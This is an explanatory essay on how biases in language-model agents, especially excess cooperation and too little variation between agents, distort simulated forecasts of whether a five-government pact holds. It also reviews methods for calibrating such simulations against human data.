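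Researchers could find out how much of the escalation comes from the game by recruiting people to play it, as Lamparth and colleagues did, although experts in a wargame are an imperfect stand-in for a cabinet. Until then, conclusions about the models themselves are safer. Matlin argues that open-ended wargames are suitable for stress-testing AI systems that might influence decisions, and that no wargame run with language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case. Such a stress test doesn't need a human baseline, because it tests the AI system.

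In their benchmark, Jensen and colleagues also asked models yes-or-no questions about whether states should cooperate with arms control agreements, a choice close to the one facing the five governments. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 69% of the time, while GPT-5.2 cooperated 56% of the time. When the researchers repeated a few of the questions with "none of the above" as a third option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. If an analyst asks simulated governments only whether they will join a pact, some refusals may come from agents that would have joined on terms they had no way to propose.

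## How errors in the agents become errors in the forecast

A forecaster wants to know whether the pact will hold, which depends on what several governments do over several years. A bias in each simulated government can produce a larger, smaller or even opposite bias in the forecast. The pacts below are illustrations, though some of their numbers come from experiments.

### Five parties and one pact

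Suppose the pact holds only if all five governments comply, and each complies with a fixed probability, whatever the others do. In Gao and Raffo's games with changing partners, several small models cooperated more than 80% of the time, while people cooperated 28.5% of the time. Neither figure measures governments, but as an illustration, suppose each simulated government complies with probability 0.80 and each real one with probability 0.285. The simulation then gives the pact a 0.80⁵ ≈ 33% chance of holding, while the true chance is 0.285⁵ ≈ 0.2%.

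| The pact holds if | Simulated governments | Real governments |
|---|---|---|
| all five comply | 33% | 0.2% |
| at least four comply | 74% | 2.5% |
| at least three comply | 94% | 14% |

The effect of the same bias on the forecast depends on the pact's rules. When all five governments must comply, the simulation overstates the chance of success more than 150-fold, but an analyst would expect the pact to fail under either estimate. When three are enough, the simulation predicts near-certain success for a pact that would probably fail. A smaller bias can also change the forecast substantially. If real governments comply 80% of the time and simulated ones 90%, the simulation puts the chance that all five comply at 59% instead of 33%.

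The calculation assumes that the governments decide independently, which is doubtful for real governments and even more so for five copies of one model. If the five copies always made the same choice, the chance that all of them complied would be 80%, not 33%.

### Feedback between the parties

Governments also react to each other. A simple way to represent this is

next year's cooperation = a + b × this year's cooperation

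where a is the cooperation that occurs regardless of what happened before, and b is how strongly parties respond to it. Let b be 0.8. With a = 0.05, cooperation settles at the level c where c = 0.05 + 0.8c, which is 25%. With a = 0.15, it settles at 75%. An error of 10 percentage points in a has become an error of 50 points in the long-run forecast.

Each year adds a new error of the original size and carries over a fraction b of the error already there. The total approaches

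error in a × (1 + b + b² + …) = error in a × 1/(1 − b)

The factor 1/(1 − b) is 2 when b is 0.5, 5 when b is 0.8 and 10 when b is 0.9. The error grows gradually. If both versions start at 50% cooperation, they are at 45% and 55% after one year, 33% and 67% after five, and 28% and 72% after ten. A check after the first year would find only a fifth of the eventual error. The average bias in Bin Tareaf's public goods games grew in a similar way.

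A slope of 0.8 is on the high side for people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a human range of 0.5 to 0.7 for how much a conditional cooperator's contribution rises with the average of the others. Slopes in that range would multiply an error by 2 to 3.3. Teo measured the same slope in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models by telling them the others' average contribution and asking for their own. It was 0.12 to 0.23 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.47 to 0.70 in one with 32 billion, so the larger model responded about as strongly as people do.

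Yet when the models played ten rounds, their contributions rose slightly on average at every size, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo concludes that the models choose a level at the start and don't update it. Under the equation, a model could also behave this way if it had the same b as people but too high an a. With b = 0.6 and a = 2 tokens, contributions that start at 10 fall towards 5. With a = 5 tokens, they rise towards 12.5. Measuring only b, how strongly an agent responds to others, wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

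Interaction can also create a bias that no single agent has. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model try to agree on one of two words. Qwen agents showed almost no preference on their own, but groups of 24 often favoured one word strongly. In one case, Llama agents preferred one word individually but the other in groups of six or more. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every group that reached agreement chose the same word.

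This was a pure coordination game, in which nobody gains by defecting, so it is only indirect evidence about pacts. But it shows that testing one agent at a time can miss the group's bias. It is also a reason to distrust near-unanimous results, since the way copies of a model interact might lead a large simulated population to keep a pact in every run.

### Why lost dispersion can make pacts look fragile

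Simulated agents usually differ from each other less than people do, and this can push a forecast in the opposite direction from prosocial bias. If an agreement between two parties survives only when both comply for three rounds, and each party complies independently with probability 0.5 in each round, the agreement has a 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, chance of surviving.

Suppose that half of all parties comply with probability 0.9 in each round and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but a quarter of all pairs consist of two reliable parties, and their agreements survive three rounds with probability 0.9⁶ = 53%. These pairs raise the overall chance of survival to 13%, about eight times what it would be if every party complied with probability 0.5. A simulation with identical agents would therefore greatly underestimate how often agreements last, even if the agents had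 the right average.

The gap grows with time. In a single round, both populations give the same 25% chance that the two parties comply, so a one-round test can't distinguish them. For the five governments, an 80% compliance rate could mean that each complies in 80% of years, or that 80% of governments always comply and the rest never do. Either way, the chance that all five comply in the first year is 33%. The chance that all five comply every year for ten years is about one in 70,000 in the first case but still 33% in the second.

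Teo found that raising a model's temperature spreads an agent's choices more widely around one typical choice but doesn't reproduce the several types that people fall into. On Teo's measure of relative dispersion, people scored 0.200 and a single model set-up scored 0.109. More randomness within each agent can also make a simulated pact more fragile, because a reliable party becomes more likely to break it by chance.

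A forecast that combines too much average cooperation with too little dispersion could still be roughly right if the two errors happen to offset each other. Correcting only one of them might then make the forecast worse.

### Comparing two policies

Analysts often hope to avoid these problems by comparing two simulations instead of relying on either one. If agents are too cooperative with and without inspections, the error might cancel when the analyst subtracts one result from the other:

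simulated effect = real effect + (error with the policy − error without it)

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that, to estimate an effect correctly, the agents' errors must not vary between the conditions being compared. An average error of zero isn't enough. Phi, one of the models in Gao and Raffo's experiment, cooperated too little with a fixed partner and too much with changing ones, so its average error was only about −3 points. But its estimate of the effect of changing partners was off by 50 points and had the wrong sign.

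The errors also fail to cancel when agents already cooperate as much as they can. If people comply 70% of the time and inspections would raise this to 85%, agents that always comply will show no effect. Subtraction also can't correct an estimate when a policy moves the agents in the wrong direction, as the option to punish did in four of Bin Tareaf's models.

Even a constant error in individual behaviour can distort a policy's estimated effect on the group. Suppose a policy raises each of five governments' chance of complying from 40% to 50% in reality and from 60% to 70% in a simulation. The simulation correctly estimates the effect on each government as 10 percentage points. But if the governments decide independently, the chance that all five comply rises from 1% to 3% in reality and from 8% to 17% in the simulation, which overstates the benefit more than fourfold. The simulation would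 still rank two such policies correctly, which may be all the analyst needs.

When agents respond to each other's cooperation, a policy that adds 4 points to their baseline cooperation, a, raises long-run cooperation by 4/(1 − b) points, where b is the strength of that response. An error in a therefore doesn't affect the forecast of the policy's effect as long as cooperation stays below 100%, but an error in b does. The forecast gain is 20 points if b is 0.8 and only 8 if b is 0.5.

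Agents that match human behaviour well before a policy is introduced may still misjudge its effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging climate action. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the effects of the 11 interventions were about twice as large as the regressions'. Across countries, the models' accuracy on answers correlated only weakly (0.10) with their accuracy on effects.

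Choosing a prompt by how well it matched people's answers made the estimated effects less accurate. The best-matching prompt, which showed the model examples of similar respondents, increased the error in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of climate action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. One reason may be that the models tied beliefs too closely to behaviour. Among people, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11, but in the simulated data it ranged from 0.39 to 0.75, depending on the prompt. A simulated government with the same flaw would be too likely to carry out what it says it supports.

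Agents can also reach the same level of cooperation as people by different means. In the sanctions game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama did so by relying on rewards, whereas people relied on punishment. A simulation of a treaty losing its penalties could therefore show little change in cooperation even if cooperation among people would collapse.

### Evidence from actual forecasts

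No published forecast appears to have failed because its simulated agents were too cooperative. The distortion in forecasts is inferred from studies that compare agents with people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) counts fifteen such comparisons in strategic games and notes that the size of the difference can rarely be extracted from them.

The best-known forecasts from simulated populations concern elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the start-up Aaru created thousands of artificial voters (Chua, *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*, 2024). They narrowly favoured Kamala Harris, who lost. A co-founder compared the result to a coin flip (Semafor, *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*, 2024), and a single miss in a close race is indeed weak evidence against a method. Roytburg (2026) reports that Aaru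 later came within 2,000 votes of the final count in New York's mayoral primary, in which nearly two million people voted. Neither result is much evidence about forecasts of pacts, because voters don't have to trust each other to keep a promise.

Simulations of diplomacy often produce no forecast that anyone could score. In *We Fed 34 News Articles Into an AI Prediction Engine*, Kale describes a run with 56 agents on whether an arrangement for Indian ships to pass through the Strait of Hormuz would last. It produced the conclusion that the arrangement was fragile, but no probability.

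The nearest thing to a failed forecast of agreement is an experiment that replayed real discussions. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated member started from the original answer of the person it represented. In the 45 groups where every person spoke, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement. The simulated versions of those groups reached full agreement 85% of the time without reasoning mode and 96% with it, overstating the human rate by 34 and 44 points.

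Shao also tested how much of the agreement came from the discussion. Without reasoning, 31% of groups agreed when the agents couldn't see each other's messages and 87% when they could, so the agents agreed too much because they influenced each other. With reasoning, 91% agreed even without seeing any messages, so the excess agreement presumably arose mostly because the agents solved the puzzle in the same way.

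The size of the error depends on how the researcher defines agreement. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while almost every agent did. Counting silent members' last recorded answers lowers the human agreement rate to 24% across all 100 groups, and leaving those members out raises it to 57%. Shao chose the comparison with the 45 groups after seeing the results, but a second method that used only the answers people submitted gave almost the same gaps.

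People lose nothing by agreeing on a puzzle, so these results may not apply to a treaty. In a much smaller test, with five groups discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents erred in the opposite direction, holding on to their opinions more stubbornly than people did.

### Asking for a probability instead

An analyst can skip the simulation and ask a model directly how likely the pact is to hold. The model can then use news reports and historical precedents, and the analyst can check its record on other questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) built such a record from 1,417 questions about events in late 2025, giving models only web pages collected beforehand. It scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better,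 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the four models tested, at 0.131.

*Agents sometimes catastrophize*, a post by FutureSearch, the company behind the study, describes mistakes by the model that were quite different from prosocial bias. The model tends to picture the most extreme version of an event, correctly judges that version unlikely, and then gives the same low probability to the whole question, including milder versions of the event.

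| Question about late 2025 | Opus 4.6's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will inspectors visit any Iranian nuclear site other than Bushehr? | 7% | They visited sites that had not been bombed |
| Will Israel and Lebanon announce direct talks? | 3% | Civilian representatives met at a UN base |
| Will the US carry out an air or drone strike in Venezuela? | 15% | A drone hit an empty dock |

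"Catastrophize" describes only part of the pattern, because it suggests a model that expects the worst. In the first two cases, the model underestimated cooperation because its reasoning assumed a diplomatic breakthrough when a modest step was enough. In the third, it underestimated violence because its reasoning assumed something close to an invasion. Asked whether the five governments will "cooperate on AI", such a model might consider only a comprehensive treaty and overlook a limited exchange of information.

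Opus 4.6 also took threats too literally. When a Nigerian university union warned of an indefinite strike, it put the chance of a new strike lasting at least a week at 72%. The union had said it would meet again before deciding, and it eventually signed an agreement with the government. A stronger forecasting system built by Liptay and colleagues gave 30%, partly because the talks were making progress.

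These examples can't show that Opus 4.6 underestimates the chance of agreement in general. The researchers picked 130 of its worst forecasts, and experts found serious reasoning errors in only 24 of them. A fairer test would compare the average forecast across all the diplomacy questions, roughly 150 of the 1,417, with how often agreements came about.

Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative of the 25 models in Affonso's games, yet its forecasts sometimes rated any cooperation by others as unlikely. A model's behavior in games is therefore a poor guide to its forecasts of what governments will do, and correcting those forecasts for the bias in its play could make them worse.

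Direct forecasts have other weaknesses. FutureSearch also found that Opus 4.6 overestimates how often past patterns will repeat. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models make worse long-range forecasts when fast growth suddenly stops. In forecasting Brazil's inflation in the 1980s, Opus 4.6 listed currency reform as something that might end the inflation, but still extrapolated the trend and overshot by a factor of about seven million.

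The good track record also comes from questions that closed within eleven weeks. A ten-year pact on a new technology has few precedents, and its outcome can't be scored for years, so even a well-tested forecaster would be making a prediction largely unlike those it was tested on.

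## Methods for calibrating simulated defection

Calibration means adjusting simulated agents, or the forecast drawn from them, to match human data, and then checking the match on data not used in the adjustment. A researcher can rewrite the agents' prompts, retrain the model, replace some of the agents, or correct the forecast directly. Each method can bring the simulated average closer to the human one, but few have passed a check in a different game.

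### Personas from measured behaviour

*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) based its agents' personas on survey data, whereas researchers often invent them. The survey had measured 1,000 Americans on 21 indicators, including altruism, trust, willingness to punish and risk aversion. Each of 1,000 agents received one respondent's scores, age, gender, country and reasoning test result. The agents then played the ultimatum game over 100 coins.

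The table shows how far the agents' choices would have to shift to match those of people in an earlier experiment, so lower values are better.

| Model | Proposers: no persona | Proposers: 21 indicators | Responders: no persona | Responders: 21 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.289 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 | 1.09 | 0.332 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.15 | 0.227 | 0.172 |

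For GPT-4o, the personas removed 69% of the distance among responders but only 18% among proposers. Responders without personas accepted almost any offer above 20 coins, while those with personas became gradually more willing to accept as offers rose, as people do. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that the personas helped responders more because a responder only has to judge an offer, which depends directly on traits such as dislike of inequality, while a proposer has to predict the responder's reaction. Cheating on a pact is more like proposing, because whether the cheater benefits depends on what the other parties do next.

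More detail didn't always help. Gemini's behavior was closer to people's in both roles with six indicators than with all 21, perhaps because it followed the longer list too literally.

The survey and the ultimatum experiment involved different people, so nobody can check whether an agent plays like the person whose scores it received. Some of the improvement may also come from giving agents different prompts, whether or not the scores in them are real. Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, and proposers without personas all had the same prompt, so their offers could hardly differ. A comparison with made-up scores would show how much the real ones contribute.

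Personas can also overshoot. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave four models profiles such as "rational" or "loss-averse" and measured eight biases that matter in finance. One was loss aversion, which is how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. A person with a loss aversion of 2.25 would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least about $225.

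| Bias | Rational profile | Biased profile | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Following the crowd | 61% | 90% | 70% |
| Anchoring on an arbitrary number | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Selling winners sooner than losers | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 |

Yee and Koh classify the first three results as strong validation, which by their definition requires a calibrated value within 20% of the human one. But the value is 33% too high for the loss-averse profile, 29% for the crowd-following profile and 56% for the anchoring profile. For the first two, the human value lies between the values for the rational and biased profiles, so a milder description of the bias might match it. For anchoring, the rational profile's value was already too high, and the biased profile's was higher still.

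In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma conclude from the same figures that models may be "calibratable" agents. That seems fair for loss aversion but not for the last row, where the best profile reached about an eighth of the human value.

The same persona can also affect models very differently. A self-interested persona cut cooperation from 100% to zero in two of the models Bin Tareaf tested. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate when the prompt described it as purely self-interested. Researchers therefore have to calibrate a persona separately for each model.

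### Agents built from interviews

A two-hour interview contains far more about a person than 21 scores. The interview-based agents mentioned at the start come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions, and each transcript went into the prompt of an agent representing that person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

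Interviews made the agents much better at predicting people's survey answers. Agents given only a person's demographic details matched 60% of that person's answers, about the same as always choosing the most popular answer. Agents given the interview matched 69%, and adding other survey responses raised this to 73%. The people themselves repeated 80% of their answers when asked again two weeks later.

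The participants also played economic games for money, and there the interviews helped much less.

| Player | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: share contributed | Trust: share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| Agents with no personal information | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Agents with demographic details | 98% | 56% | 54% |
| Agents with interviews | 75% | 54% | 51% |
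| Agents with interviews and surveys | 70% | 56% | 52% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the interviews reduced the prosocial bias from 34 percentage points to 11. In the other two games, including public goods, the agents were too selfish by 17 to 20 points, and the interviews made this slightly worse.

The interviews were also of little use for predicting who would defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between an agent's choice and its person's choice was 0.08, which implies that agents representing cooperators cooperated about 78% of the time and agents representing defectors about 70%. People weren't very consistent themselves, with a correlation of 0.31 between their own choices two weeks apart. Across the five games, the agents' choices typically varied less than half as much as people's.

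Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of what people do. Agents built from interviews were also too responsive to changes in a situation, typically overstating treatment effects about fivefold in five psychology experiments, compared with eightfold for agents given only demographic details.

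Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. A shorter interview might be nearly as useful, because agents given a random fifth of the transcript still matched 67% of survey answers.

### Fine-tuning on theories and on people

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, so that the change no longer depends on the prompt. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* used it to give GPT-4o explicit goals. The researchers wrote down what an agent should value:

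value = (1 − κ) × expected points + κ × expected points if the other player acted the same way

An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 0.5 gives equal weight to its own interest and to the moral question "what if everyone did this?" For each goal, the researchers worked out the best choices in 400 versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. They then trained GPT-4o on the solutions. The human figures in the table come from 112 people in an earlier experiment.

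| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained to be moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after the other defected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |

Training eliminated the selfish agent's cooperation when it moved second, but not when it moved first. Cooperating first can be a selfish choice if it makes the other player more likely to cooperate. But the agent put the chance of the other player cooperating at 50% if it cooperated and 47% if it defected. Given those beliefs, in the version with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, cooperating would earn it about 28 points on average and defecting about 50. The researchers think the agent may have kept cooperating because they deliberately included many training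 examples in which cooperating first was the best selfish choice. It seems to have learned the usual answer in those examples instead of how to calculate which choice earns more.

The training also carried over poorly to other games. A selfish player should never return money in the trust game, but this agent did so 55% of the time. In one ultimatum game, it rejected every offer of 15 points, even though rejecting left it with only 10. People accepted that offer 81% of the time, and GPT-4o without the training accepted it 54% of the time.

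Agents can be trained to imitate people rather than to follow a theory. Centaur (Binz and colleagues, 2025), for example, is a model fine-tuned on human choices from Psych-101, a dataset of psychology experiments written out as text. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) classifies 44% of these experiments as tasks in which people try to maximise a reward, typically by learning which of several options gives the highest reward. A person choosing between slot machines doesn't have to decide whether to forgive a broken promise, so a model could predict such choices well and still be wrong about how people behave in a pact.

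Critics also doubt that a model resembles a person just because it predicts human choices. Ziems and colleagues cite Bowers and colleagues (2025), who object that language models often violate human cognitive limits. For example, people forget what happened ten rounds ago, while a model can read the whole history in its prompt. If a model makes human-like choices through a different process, it may stop doing so when the task changes.

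To test fine-tuning on human data, Park and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews, surveys and choices in economic games, then tested it on the other participants. It came closer to people's choices than the untrained agents did, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer. It contributed 90% in the public goods game, where people contributed 74%, and sent 90% in the trust game, where people sent 68%. Training had replaced the untrained agents' negative bias with a positive one of nearly the same size.

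### Replacing some of the agents

Mixing different types of agent requires no training. Suppose the agents cooperate 80% of the time and people 28.5%, the rate in Brussels when partners changed every round. If a share w of the agents always defect and the rest stay as they are, the population's cooperation rate is

(1 − w) × 80%

This equals 28.5% when w is about 64%. The only human data needed is the target rate, and the average will match by construction.

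The match holds only under the rules used to calibrate it. When the people in Brussels kept the same partner, they cooperated 56.1% of the time. The mixed population cannot exceed 36%, because 64% of its members always defect. An analyst using this mixture to study the effect of longer-lasting relationships would find that cooperation rose by at most 7 percentage points, when the true increase was 28.

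Constant defectors also can't respond to a sanction or an apology, and 64% is probably far too high a share, since only 25% of the students studied by Gächter and colleagues defected every time. Using one extreme type to match the average therefore distorts how much behavior varies between players. Adding players who choose at random has similar limits.

In small groups, the result can also depend on whether the researcher fixes the number of defectors or assigns defection by chance. If exactly three of five governments are constant defectors, a pact that needs three compliant members fails in every run. If each government instead has a 64% chance of being a defector, the pact holds in about 14% of runs in its first year.

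A better mixture would include conditional cooperators as well as agents that always defect or always cooperate, in the proportions found in human experiments. Grujić and colleagues simulated such a mixture with simple programs and reproduced the spread in behavior among their volunteers. This method needs much more data, because the researcher has to follow each person over many rounds to identify their type.

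### Correcting the result with a human sample

An analyst can also leave the agents alone and correct the estimate. This requires a matched sample, in which some people play the game and agents representing those same people play it too. The difference between them estimates the agents' error:

corrected rate = simulated rate + (human rate − agent rate in the matched sample)

Suppose a large simulation gives a cooperation rate of 0.80. In the matched sample, people average 0.30 and their agents 0.78. The corrected rate is 0.80 + (0.30 − 0.78) = 0.32.

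Angelopoulos and colleagues published this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Broska, Howes and Van Loon adapted it to language models in 2025 as the mixed subjects design, and *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) cites both. The agents don't have to be accurate, because the correction removes the average error, however large, as long as the matched people represent the population of interest.

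But the simulation may add very little. Suppose the matched sample has 100 people and the agents' choices don't predict who will cooperate. The corrected cooperation rate of 32% then has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The 100 people alone give an estimate of 30%, with a margin of about 9 points, so the analyst would do better to use the human data alone.

The agents help only if they can predict which people will cooperate. In this example, the correlation between an agent's choice and the choice of the person it simulates would have to be above about 0.45. For Park and colleagues' interview agents in the prisoner's dilemma, it was 0.08. A refined version of the method gives less weight to agents that predict poorly, so that they can't make the estimate much worse. With this version, adding agents to a sample of 100 people would make it as informative as a sample of about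 101 if the correlation were 0.08, or 133 if it were 0.5.

The correction also applies only to the quantity and the rules measured in the matched sample. To correct the estimated effect of inspections, the analyst needs people who play with inspections and people who play without them. Correcting the chance that a five-member pact survives requires groups of five people who play the whole pact. Each group provides only one observation, so the sample must include many groups, and an analyst who can recruit that many has less reason to simulate.

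### Will better models remove the problem?

Ziems and colleagues tested whether predictions of human behaviour improve as models grow. They measured the errors of 85 small base models, trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, on opinion surveys, the Psych-101 experiments and a long-running study of Americans' lives. In all three areas, errors fell steadily as the amount of computation used in training increased. The researchers then used 35 larger base models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate how accuracy changes as these errors fall.

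The estimated gains from more computing power vary widely. In one learning experiment, the best model predicted 72% of people's choices, and reaching 90% would take about 40 times as much computing power. For predicting how individual Americans would answer a later survey, a gain of 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much. These estimates are rough because they extend the trend far beyond the models that Ziems and colleagues measured.

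Models aren't expected to improve much with scale alone on at least a third of the behavioural experiments, including some on risk aversion and some in which people apply what they learned in one task to another. Fine-tuning didn't change this much. Ziems and colleagues trained models of several sizes on Psych-101 and examined five of the experiments where scale helped least. In four of them, the largest model was not significantly better than the smallest.

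Progress may also be uneven between countries. Differences in general ability explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 6% for Pakistanis, about whom the training text contains much less. In a simulation of five governments, a better model might therefore portray some more accurately but not others. The study tested individual base models on single choices, so it doesn't show whether scale improves interaction between agents. In Bin Tareaf's games, larger models did not reliably behave more like humans.

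*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* argues that some of the gap will remain however good the models become. Its author, Teo, writes a person's choice as

human choice = rational choice + δ

where δ is the systematic effect of people's limited ability to calculate. A language model has read the solutions to well-known games and can reproduce the rational choice without facing those limits, so its δ is close to zero. If so, models can stand in for people only where people are already close to the rational choice.

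In the price-forecasting experiments, GPT-4 resembled people in the crop-like market, where people soon reach the rational price. But Gemini 3 Flash never produced the bubbles that people usually create in the stock-like market.

However, the argument fails for many models in this field. Teo's review includes a comparison in which people cooperate 37% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and a model cooperates 65% of the time, so the people are closer to rational defection. The argument suits recent reasoning models better, since o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated when *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* tested them.

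Teo also predicts that δ is at least half a standard deviation larger when people face a particular opponent than when they face an anonymous crowd. Nobody has tested this with people and models under the same conditions. If the prediction is right, treaties are a hard case, since governments know whom they are dealing with.

### Testing on a different game

A calibrated simulation needs to pass a test that its designers didn't use to adjust it. For the five governments' pact, an analyst could proceed as follows:

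1. Adjust the agents on one game with human data, such as the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. Then fix the prompts and settings.
2. Run a different game without further changes, such as a public goods game in which players can punish each other. Decide beforehand how close to the human results the agents must come.
3. Compare the average in every round, not only the first.
4. Compare the dispersion between individuals.
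5. Compare how often agents and people cooperate after others have cooperated and after others have defected.
6. Repeat all of this with models from several developers, and with the options in a different order and the rules in different words.
7. Run the pact on every model that passes, and report the full range of results.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that differences between a model's answers to the same prompt may be more like one person's changes of mind than differences between people. In step 4, the analyst should therefore run several agents, each several times, and check whether answers vary more between agents than between runs of the same agent.

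Teo suggests using at least five rewordings with the same meaning in step 6. People's departures from the rational choice should stay fairly stable across them, but a model repeating familiar text may change its behaviour.

Suppose the analyst tries five models and two fail the test on the second game. The other three put the pact's chance of surviving at 15%, 35% and 60%. The analyst should then report "15 to 60%, with two of five models excluded" rather than the 37% average, which would suggest more precision than the simulation has. If no model passes, the simulation doesn't support any probability. If the analyst keeps changing the agents until one passes, the second game has become part of the adjustment, and the analyst needs a third game for the test.

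The interview agents and the agent trained to be selfish would both fail at step 2. Estimates of a policy's effect need a separate test, because Li and Ji found that simulations that match people's answers more closely can give worse estimates of effects.

### From students to states and firms

Passing these tests would show that the agents play like the people in the experiments, most of whom were students or online volunteers. Governments differ from these participants in ways that could raise or lower cooperation.

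One difference is that governments decide collectively. Suppose a cabinet of nine ministers votes on whether to keep a pact, and each minister independently has the 37% chance of cooperating that people have in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A majority would vote to keep it only 21% of the time, a drop of 16 points due entirely to the voting rule. Real ministers also persuade each other, follow a leader and listen to officials, so the true figure could be quite different.

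The stakes also differ. Yee and Koh cite laboratory evidence that loss aversion is usually stronger with real money than in hypothetical choices, and note that living through a crash shapes how traders behave. A head of government faces voters, allies and courts, and may have spent decades in negotiations.

Firms could be less generous than students because managers answer to owners who want profits, and a firm that keeps sacrificing profit may lose its funding or go out of business. But firms also deal with the same partners for years and can sign enforceable contracts, both of which make cooperation profitable.

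Better human data would come from people who make such decisions. Lamparth and colleagues' wargame came closer to this by using 214 national security experts, although they knew that no lives depended on their choices. Past treaties and business agreements involve the right actors and real stakes, but their outcomes may be in the model's training data. The analyst would have to use agreements whose outcomes became known only after that data ends, and there won't be many. If there were 30 and half had held, the underlying rate at which such agreements hold could still be anywhere from about 33 to 67%.
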